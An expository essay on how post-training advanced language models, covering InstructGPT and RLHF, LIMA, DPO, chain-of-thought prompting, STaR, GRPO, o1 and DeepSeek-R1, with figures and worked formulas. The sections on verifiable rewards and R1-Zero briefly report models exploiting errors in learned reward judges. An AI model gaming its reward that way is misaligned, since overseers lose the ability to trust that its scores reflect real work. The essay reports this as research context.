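Raters preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The result held with contractors who had produced none of the training data.

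A good prompt narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and OpenAI used the best of their attempts. Raters preferred the large InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this prompt 71% of the time, compared with 85% when GPT-3 didn't have it.

InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of its answers on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and although it gave about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, it gave more when asked to be toxic.

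The extra compute was small. OpenAI reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the demonstration stage of the largest model and 60 for the full method, which is about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in this kind of training was more cost-effective than investing in larger models.

### Why the ratio of 135 is hard to interpret

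In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and InstructGPT had 1.3 billion, a ratio of about 135. OpenAI pre-trained both on the same amount of text, so the ratio of pre-training compute was also about 135. Raters preferred the smaller model, which might suggest that the method improved results more than 135 times the compute would have. From OpenAI's chart of raters' preferences, Davidson and colleagues estimated that training on demonstrations improved a prompted GPT-3 more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and that reinforcement learning then added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. They multiplied the two to get a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900.

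Taken literally, that figure means an untuned model would need more than 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute, about 30 times what the largest Llama 3 used, to please raters as much as the large InstructGPT did. Davidson and colleagues call the number overly optimistic, because InstructGPT's training directly maximised raters' preference. They also suspect that combining several methods yields less than the product of their separate gains.

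A more basic problem is that scaling laws predict loss, and loss and human preference can move in opposite directions. In OpenAI's first stage, loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, yet raters liked the model better after further passes. A formula for loss therefore cannot predict how much compute GPT-3 would need to satisfy raters. If a larger model still fails to answer the question, raters may hardly notice the improvement from extra compute. In that case, almost any method that makes the model answer will have an enormous compute-equivalent gain.

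Apart from raters' preferences, Davidson and colleagues found little or no compute-equivalent gain on many standard language benchmarks and a gain above 130 on three, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA figure, which comes from the small InstructGPT beating the large untuned GPT-3, is doubtful. Ouyang and colleagues report that the small InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. If both comparisons used the same version and prompts, the small untuned model must also have beaten the large one. In that case, more compute made the score worse, and the gain of 130 would be due to the weak baseline.

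On a task that needed more skill, the small model's advantage vanished. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence when told what was wrong with it:

| Approximate size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion parameters | 38.5% | 35.6% |

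Size accounts for nearly all of the differences, and RLHF for almost none.

### New abilities or old ones

People who consider RLHF a breakthrough usually point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 after training it with much the same method as InstructGPT. For most of the public, it was the first language model worth using. Earlier models had fallen short in part because about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and GPT-3 often failed even to attempt the task.

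This training may also mostly bring out what the base model can already do. Some evidence comes from InstructGPT, which could follow instructions about code and in languages other than English, although its post-training data contained very little of either. GPT-3, without any post-training, answered one of OpenAI's example questions about code roughly half the time.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), mostly at Meta, stated this view as the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA*. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a few examples should be enough. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning, and asked raters to compare its answers with those of other models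 on 300 prompts:

| Compared with | Raters judged LIMA equal or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |

Raters also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, so the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. In tests on a smaller model, filtering for good answers and using more varied questions both raised scores, whereas adding more data of the same kind did not necessarily help.

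These results are weaker evidence against RLHF than they look. The percentages include ties, so raters still preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. Only the 52,000-example model shared LIMA's base model, so differences in pre-training may explain the other results. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the people who wrote them had been in contact with those who wrote training prompts. LIMA was also less reliable on prompts with malicious intent, responding safely to only 6 of 10.

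Fine-tuning on a thousand examples is still training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) goes further and considers whether examples in the prompt could replace post-training. OpenAI's experiment with a prompted GPT-3 gives a partial answer for the models of 2022. By Davidson and colleagues' reading, an hour's search for a prompt improved GPT-3's ratings more than a 130-fold increase in size, but raters still preferred the model trained with the full method 71% of the time.

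The two views are compatible if one separates ability from reliability. A base model that answers a question correctly half the time has the ability but is too unreliable to sell. Post-training on this scale seems to have added little knowledge, but it made the model routinely show abilities that users had previously needed careful prompting to get.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF with PPO is awkward to run, since developers must train a separate reward model and then keep a reinforcement learning process stable. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that they could leave out both steps. The third stage of RLHF looks for the model that maximises the average reward minus the penalty for drift, and this problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

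π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer and raises it if the reward is high. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The preference loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the model's own probabilities:

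loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_start(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_start(y_l|x)))

If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference inside σ is log 4. The predicted chance that a rater would choose the preferred answer is then 0.8. At the start of training, when neither probability has changed, it is 0.5. Developers can minimise this loss with ordinary training, much as they would train on demonstrations.

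Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did as well as PPO-based methods or better, with almost no tuning. They left open how well it works on prompts unlike those in training, and whether too much optimization also makes its results worse. DPO's success suggests that reinforcement learning was a convenient way to learn from human preferences, and that the essential parts were the comparisons and the penalty. Reinforcement learning has a different role when a computer can check the answers.

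### Data or algorithm

Two 2025 descriptions of DPO discuss the benefits of the training method, but not how much of the improvement comes from the data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* credits DPO with simpler and more stable training, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* points out that a poorly trained reward model can spoil the result, which is a reason to avoid having one. These advantages help whoever runs the training, but they do not imply that a model gives better answers when trained on the same comparisons. The experiments that come closest to separating the effect of the data from that of the algorithm date from 2020 to 2023.

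OpenAI ran the most informative comparison for InstructGPT. It trained the large GPT-3 model on about a million examples from the FLAN datasets, and separately on about a million from T0's. Raters preferred the same GPT-3 trained on OpenAI's 13,000 demonstrations to the FLAN and T0 versions about 70% and 73% of the time. The algorithm and base model were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the data. The test prompts favoured OpenAI's data because they came from the same source, but that was also the point, since they reflected what customers wanted.

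Adding comparisons and reinforcement learning made a similar difference. The full InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against the model trained only on demonstrations. But this step changed both the algorithm and the data, and no experiment in the InstructGPT study separates their effects. Stiennon and colleagues had noted the same gap in 2020. Their comparisons had taken thousands of hours of raters' time, so they could not also test what the same effort would have achieved if raters had written good summaries instead.

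DPO partly separates the effect of RLHF's algorithm from that of its data, because it replaces the algorithm, keeps the human preference comparisons, and gets similar results. Together with LIMA, this suggests that data was the larger factor. But the two are hard to separate fully, because RLHF's most original feature is that it can learn from judgements of the model's own answers, which ordinary training on demonstrations cannot use.

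### Gains from other post-training methods

Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains for other ways of improving a finished model, again on the test each method was designed for. The extra training is expressed as a share of pre-training compute.

| Method | Test | Gain | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on people's use of a web browser | Factual questions | Above 13 | 0.01% |
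| Train a second model to pick the best of 100 solutions | School mathematics | Above 26 | 0.05% |
| Train that second model on step-by-step human checks | Mathematics | About 8 | 0.001% |
| Train on cleaned scientific papers | Harder mathematics | Above 67 | 10% |
| Train on explanations written by a larger model | Range of benchmarks | About 10 | 2.5% |
| Train on the model's own checked programming solutions | Programming | Above 22 | 0.04% |

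Most of the gains in the survey exceeded 5, and the training usually cost less than 1% of what pre-training cost. The picking method also made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce. Imitating a larger model requires access to one, so it cannot improve the best model in the world.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they caution against relying on any single figure. Their model of how scores rise with compute put the gain from the cleaned papers, combined with taking the most common of many answers, at 1.2 million on one mathematics test, which they regard as implausible. Their estimates of the compute used are also uncertain. For InstructGPT they estimated 0.31% of pre-training compute, a fifth of the 1.6% OpenAI reported, apparently because they did not count the pre-training text mixed into the third stage. Their finding that the improvements took little compute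 is more secure. Even if OpenAI's figure is right, adding 1.6% to a pre-training run could not have improved raters' opinion by a comparable amount.

### Was it a breakthrough?

The gain ranges from nothing to more than a hundredfold, depending on the test. Measures of pre-training efficiency exclude it.

If compute grows 4.1 times a year, a 135-fold gain is worth about three and a half years of growth and a 3,900-fold gain nearly six, both below the ten years that AI Impacts would call a moderate discontinuity. But this comparison assumes that growth in compute would have raised raters' opinion at all, and OpenAI's results give little reason to think so. Ouyang and colleagues argue that a larger model does not inherently follow instructions better, because its training objective is still to predict the next word on a web page. More compute would have made GPT-3's successors easier to prompt,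 but they would probably still have needed some training to reliably treat a question as a question. This is the best support for the new-ideas view from this stage, though a modest amount of well-chosen data might have been enough for that training.

Instruction tuning would have arrived without any one of the groups that developed it. FLAN and T0 appeared a month apart, and both built on earlier collections of tasks with written instructions. It is less clear whether the same is true of RLHF. Another group published a summarisation method based on human ratings in the same month as Ziegler and colleagues, and the mathematics of learning from comparisons dates from 1952. But Paul Christiano is an author of all four papers from the Atari work to InstructGPT, and the first was partly motivated by the worry that AI systems will pursue goals their designers did not intend. Without him and his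 co-authors, RLHF might have come a year or two later, because companies with a product to improve would have had good reason to collect users' judgements by 2022 or 2023. Those companies might well have started with something simpler, such as training on a thousand good answers.

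## Chain-of-thought prompting, 2020 to 2023

Post-training got language models to attempt the tasks users set, but they often answered multi-step problems immediately and incorrectly. Researchers at Google published chain-of-thought prompting as a remedy in 2022, but some GPT-3 users had found the idea in 2020.

### Written steps before 2022

Researchers trained neural networks to write out their working before large language models existed. For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling et al. (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written explanation of the answer. A third came from sources such as graduate admission practice tests, and crowd workers wrote the rest. The researchers' recurrent network built an explanation from small instructions, such as copying a word or dividing two numbers, before choosing an answer. Standard networks did no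 better than guessing, and this one nearly doubled their accuracy.

Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery that GPT-3 could reason step by step without special training to July 2020. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found that the model usually failed at multiplication but could often get the answer if they had a fictional character work through the problem step by step. An early user's post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list by having one copy of the model return the first item and another keep the running total. The user nearly gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked, and GPT-3 still struggled with large sums. One commenter warned that such demonstrations make it easy to overlook how much of the work the person is doing.

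In 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published a prompt that told GPT-3 to split a problem into steps, but they did not measure its effect systematically. Later that year, in *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues had models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, for example, the model writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, and then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8.

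Nye and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while those without one failed at every size. Only the scratchpad models solved any sums of nine or ten digits. With prompting alone, using four worked examples, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without one. But after training on a small set of real Python programs, the scratchpad model predicted the output correctly for 5% of programs, compared with 10% for a model trained to answer directly.

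### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to ordinary language in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Jason Wei had also led the work on FLAN. The table paraphrases the chain-of-thought paper's opening illustration.

| Part of the text | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | The same |
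| Example answer | 11 | He had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many are left? | The same |
| Model's answer | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9 (right) |

The prompts differ only in the example answer. The model continues the pattern in the prompt, so it also writes out steps for the new question.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for four of their five sets of mathematics problems. They tested five families of models without training them further. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, for two of the families.

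| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| InstructGPT | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Making PaLM 68 times as large added 53 points when the prompt included reasoning steps, but only 13 when it did not. Gwern calls this "hidden scaling" because the larger models had improved in a way that did not show up with the usual prompt.

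The smallest models did worse when prompted to write out their steps because the steps were fluent but illogical. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found that in most of them the model had misunderstood the question or left out a step. When asked how many 6-inch pieces a 4-foot wire makes, this model multiplied 4 by 6, while the largest PaLM converted the wire to 48 inches and divided by 6. Adding a calculator raised the largest model's score by less than 2 points, so arithmetic errors were not the main problem.

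"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) also reports tests of other explanations for why the steps helped, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, and 14.3% when they gave steps before the answers. When the steps came after the answer, it solved 6.1%, so the steps did more than remind the model of relevant knowledge. When a row of dots replaced the steps, it solved 6.4%, so extra tokens alone did not help.

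The wording of the examples mattered less than whether they contained steps. Steps written by three people all gave large gains on the mathematics problems, but on a toy task of tracking coin flips, accuracy ranged from 71% to nearly 100% depending on who wrote the steps. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

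### "Let's think step by step"

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples. They added a short phrase after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, the phrase made a large difference to the latest InstructGPT model:

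| Phrase before the model's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

On the MultiArith benchmark, accuracy was 33.8% when the prompt included eight examples with answers but no steps, and 93.0% when the eight examples showed the steps. On GSM8K, adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" to a prompt without examples raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%.

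Some of the other gains came from the wording of the request for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% when it answered directly, far worse than guessing. Rewording the request raised that score to 54.3%, about the same as when the model reasoned in steps. On MultiArith, the same rewording raised the direct score only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so it doesn't explain the large gain from steps there.

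### A discovery about large models or an invention

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and Google's *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (2022) gave the same figure. But Wei and colleagues' results suggest a less definite threshold, since including reasoning steps in the prompt's examples tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The threshold also depends on the prompt. On the same problems, Kojima and colleagues' phrase "Let's think step by step" raised that model's score only from 7.0% to 10.5%.

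Performance depends on more than model size. Kojima and colleagues tested three OpenAI models that presumably all had 175 billion parameters. With the prompt "Let's think step by step", the original GPT-3 scored 19.0% on MultiArith, an early InstructGPT model 47.8%, and a later one 78.7%. OpenAI had published few details of the training data, so the cause is unclear, but part of the apparent effect of scale must come from differences in training.

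Still, the original GPT-3 already had some of the ability. It solved 8.1% of the MultiArith problems when given eight ordinary examples and 44.3% when given eight worked examples. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, notes that the technique was published 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. He takes this as a sign that people can be late to discover that a public model can do much more than they had thought, and that tests before release may miss such abilities.

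This makes the prompting method look like a discovery about models that scaling had already produced. Writing out steps is an older idea, however, and did not need large models. The 2017 network was tiny by later standards, and Nye and colleagues' models learned to add with at most 1 billion parameters. Those models had to train on written steps for a particular task, whereas a prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* describes the work of 2021 and 2022 as combining prompting from the GPT-3 paper with the explanations of 2017.

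### Why writing steps helps

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, so it does the same amount of sequential computation whether the next token completes a common phrase or answers a hard problem. Nye and colleagues suggested that this is partly why models failed at long calculations. Each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, so the model can build on an earlier result with another 96 layers of computation. Written steps also serve as memory, because the model can attend to them later.

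Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and somebody swaps pairs of cups many times. A model that answers immediately has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps within its layers, but if it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to do one easy update at a time, however many swaps there are.

In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. A transformer of constant size can do both if it writes out the derivation. The proof assumes that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. In their experiments, transformers trained to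 answer directly failed, while those trained on written derivations learned the tasks.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it takes. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve, including the one with the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

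These theorems are consistent with the dots experiment. A row of dots gives the model more tokens to process but no intermediate results to build on. However, the proofs concern what a network could represent given inputs of unlimited length, not what it learns from web text. School problems need only a few steps, which might well fit within 96 layers.

Gwern offers a simpler account that may explain more of the results on short problems. If a model gets each step right with probability P, it gets all n steps right with probability Pⁿ. Over five steps, 60% accuracy per step gives about 8% overall, 90% gives 59%, and 99% gives 95%. A small model would therefore gain little from writing out steps, while a moderate improvement in accuracy per step could look like a sudden new ability. Gwern also speculates that models answer immediately by default because people rarely show their working in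 the text used for training.

### Where the method stops helping

The 2022 experiments showed uneven gains. On word problems that take a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% whether or not it wrote out its steps. On CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions such as where someone would find a crowd, writing out steps raised its score only from 78.1% to 79.9% and lowered the large InstructGPT's from 79.5% to 73.5%. On about 5% of GSM8K problems, PaLM was right when it answered directly but wrong when told to think step by step, though technical faults caused some of these failures.

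A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Kojima and colleagues checked 50 correct CommonsenseQA answers and found faulty reasoning in 22% of them; often the model had listed several options and the scoring program took the first. Wei and colleagues found only one or two such cases in 50 on GSM8K, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) gives the broadest evidence on where chain-of-thought prompting helps. It combines results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought helped substantially in mathematics and formal logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer. On many of the problems where chain-of-thought helped, models did even better when they translated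 the problem into symbols and passed it to a solver program.

By then developers were training models to write out steps unprompted, and Gwern notes that by 2023 training on such text had become standard. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested models on graduate-level science questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. Models not specially trained to reason improved slightly on average, but sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Models trained to reason gained little or nothing and took longer to respond. OpenAI also advises users of its reasoning models to leave the instruction out, since the models already work in steps. The instruction has lost most of its value because training now produces the same behaviour, so these results don't show that the steps no longer matter.

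### Judging the advance

With chain-of-thought prompting, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM solved more GSM8K problems than the 540-billion-parameter model did without it. On that test, the method raised the score more than a roughly ninefold increase in model size did, which makes it equivalent to at least a year and a half of growth in compute at 4.1 times a year. Extrapolating from the two models' scores without the method would make it equivalent to using a model tens of thousands of times larger, but two points are too few to support that estimate. On CommonsenseQA the gain was close to nothing, and prompting cannot change pre-training loss.

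With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM scored 56.9% on GSM8K. This was hardly a break in trend, since the best published score was already 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model to check its solutions. But PaLM needed eight examples instead of thousands of training problems.

The strongest support for the new-ideas view is theoretical. If the proofs apply in practice, no feasible increase in size would let a model solve long enough problems in a single pass, whereas a model that writes out steps could still solve them. But judging by the prompting results alone, scale was just as necessary, since PaLM with 8 billion parameters gained nothing from the same examples.

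Several people found the method within two years. The three academic papers of 2021 and 2022 are weak evidence of independent discovery, since all involved researchers at Google and the scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers share a co-author. The AI Dungeon players and Reynolds and McDonell are better evidence because they worked outside the large laboratories. Testing the idea took no training and only a few lines of text, but it required access to a very large model, which few people had in 2020. Without the Google papers, somebody else would probably have published a careful measurement within months.

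## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2022 to 2025

A prompt can only draw out reasoning steps that a model can already write. From 2022, researchers also trained models to write better steps, using the models' own attempts as training data. DeepSeek published a full recipe for this kind of training in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1.

### Training on a model's own solutions

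*STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which needs problems with known answers but no worked solutions. The researchers prompt a model with a few examples so that it writes out steps for each problem, and they keep the attempts that reach the right answer. Where the model fails, they show it the right answer, ask for steps that lead there, and keep those too. They then train the model on the steps they kept and have it try the problems again. On CommonsenseQA, the test of everyday questions, a model trained this way did about as well as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

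The method needs a starting model that can already solve some problems, and GPT-2 could not start improving even on arithmetic. It also works badly on yes-or-no questions, where a model is often right by luck and so trains on many bad reasoning steps.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI addressed the problem of unsound reasoning steps. People labelled the individual steps of many solutions, and a *process reward model* learned to predict the labels. OpenAI used this model to pick the best of many solutions, not to retrain the solver. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues with first showing that checks on individual steps improve mathematical reasoning. The labels were expensive because mathematics needs expert annotators, as *MM-PRM* (2025) points out, and about a fifth of them were wrong, according to *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues,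 2024). Later groups replaced the annotators by having the model finish a solution many times from a given step and using the share of right answers as the step's score.

### The training loop

Shao and colleagues also introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek later used for R1. It repeats four steps.

For each question, the current model writes a group of answers. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Shao and colleagues used 64 answers per question.

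Each answer then receives a reward. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, a program can run tests.

The next step turns the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better each answer did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Finally, an optimiser changes the model's parameters to increase this objective, averaged over all questions:

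J = (1/G) Σ_i [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β KL_i ]

G is the number of answers in the group. The ratio ρ_i is the probability the model now gives to answer i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip function limits ρ_i to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the objective doesn't reward large changes based on one small group of answers. The term β KL_i penalizes drift from a reference model, as in RLHF. Shao and colleagues estimate KL_i as p − log p − 1, where p is the reference model's probability for the answer divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. In practice they apply the formula to each token and average the results.

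Suppose the model writes four answers and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The table shows the objective partway through an update, with ε = 0.2 and invented values of ρ.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | ρ | ρ × A | Clipped ρ × A | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 1 | +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
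| 2, correct | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 4, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Before the update, every ρ was 1 and the objective was zero. The last column now averages 0.15. The optimiser can still raise the objective by making answer 1 more likely and answer 3 less likely. Moving ρ further past the limits for answers 2 and 4 would not raise it. If β is 0.001, as in R1's training, and the reference is the model that wrote the answers, the penalty is about 0.00006, which is too small to matter much.

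If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage rises to +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so a rare success has a large effect. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, compares each answer's reward with the prediction of a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. This network has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is hard when a long chain of thought may later change direction. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, which saves the memory the second network would need. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) compared the two algorithms on MATH, a set of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after tuning.

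Shao and colleagues show that GRPO and the older methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, STaR-style filtering, DPO and PPO, all change the parameters by the same basic formula. They differ in where the answers come from, what scores them, and how much weight each answer gets. In the example above, filtering would give the two correct answers a weight of 1 and ignore the wrong ones. In tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, filtering worked better when the answers came from the current model instead of the starting one. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, worked better still.

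GRPO produced modest gains, raising a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek had earlier raised the base model's score from 12.5% to 36.2% by training it on 500 billion more tokens, mostly mathematical web pages. Reinforcement learning also did not raise the chance that at least one of many sampled answers was right. Shao and colleagues concluded that it had made the model more likely to give right answers it could already find, and suggested that their narrow set of questions might be the reason.

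### Rewards from a program

Shao and colleagues still took their rewards from a learned model, trained on answers that a rule had marked right or wrong. The Allen Institute for AI removed the learned model in Tülu 3, an open set of post-training methods from November 2024. It used the result of the rule's check directly as the reward and named the approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

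OpenAI's summarisation experiments had already shown that a model learns to exploit a learned judge's errors. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the same applies to judges of individual steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts learned judges with a programmed check of the final answer, which leaves much less to exploit. Such a check can still reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it works only where a program can recognise a right answer.

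### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought, but published neither the algorithm nor the size of the run. According to DeepLearning.AI's review *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, o1-preview outscored GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, by 43 percentage points on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, and by 22 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. The review also reports that o1-preview reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, while GPT-4o reached the 11th.

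OpenAI's results showed that the approach worked, but outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from other changes to the model or its data. DeepSeek's publication made that easier to judge.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, with no supervised stage. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then an answer, each between markers. The reward was the sum of a score for a correct answer and a score for the right format. Guo and colleagues used no learned reward model because they had seen models exploit such rewards in long runs.

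Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Over 10,400 steps the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, with a length limit of 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The low starting figure exaggerates the gain, since DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary post-training scored 39.2%. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

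The model's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait", almost absent early on, became common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues attribute the growing length solely to the model's own adaptation, but they also report that length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when they doubled the limit on answer length.

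R1-Zero had also been trained on human reasoning, and possibly on other models' reasoning, before reinforcement learning began. The pre-training text for its base model, DeepSeek-V3, contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not include these deliberately. "Pure" reinforcement learning therefore describes only the post-training.

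### The supervised stages of R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English and Chinese, and did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages to correct this:

1. Staff took R1-Zero's correct answers to several thousand questions. People and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a readable, conversational style, and DeepSeek trained the base model on the result.
2. Reinforcement learning followed, with programmed checks and a bonus for keeping to one language.
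3. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, mostly from the stage 2 model, added 200,000 samples of other tasks, and trained on all of them.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
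| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| ArenaHard (preference on open questions) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The supervised stages did little for mathematics. R1's AIME score fell 19 points in the first supervised stage and ended two points above R1-Zero's. R1 finished below R1-Zero on the science questions. The supervised stages helped far more with following instructions and general usefulness. Programming improved at every stage, so the table cannot show which kind of training mattered more there.

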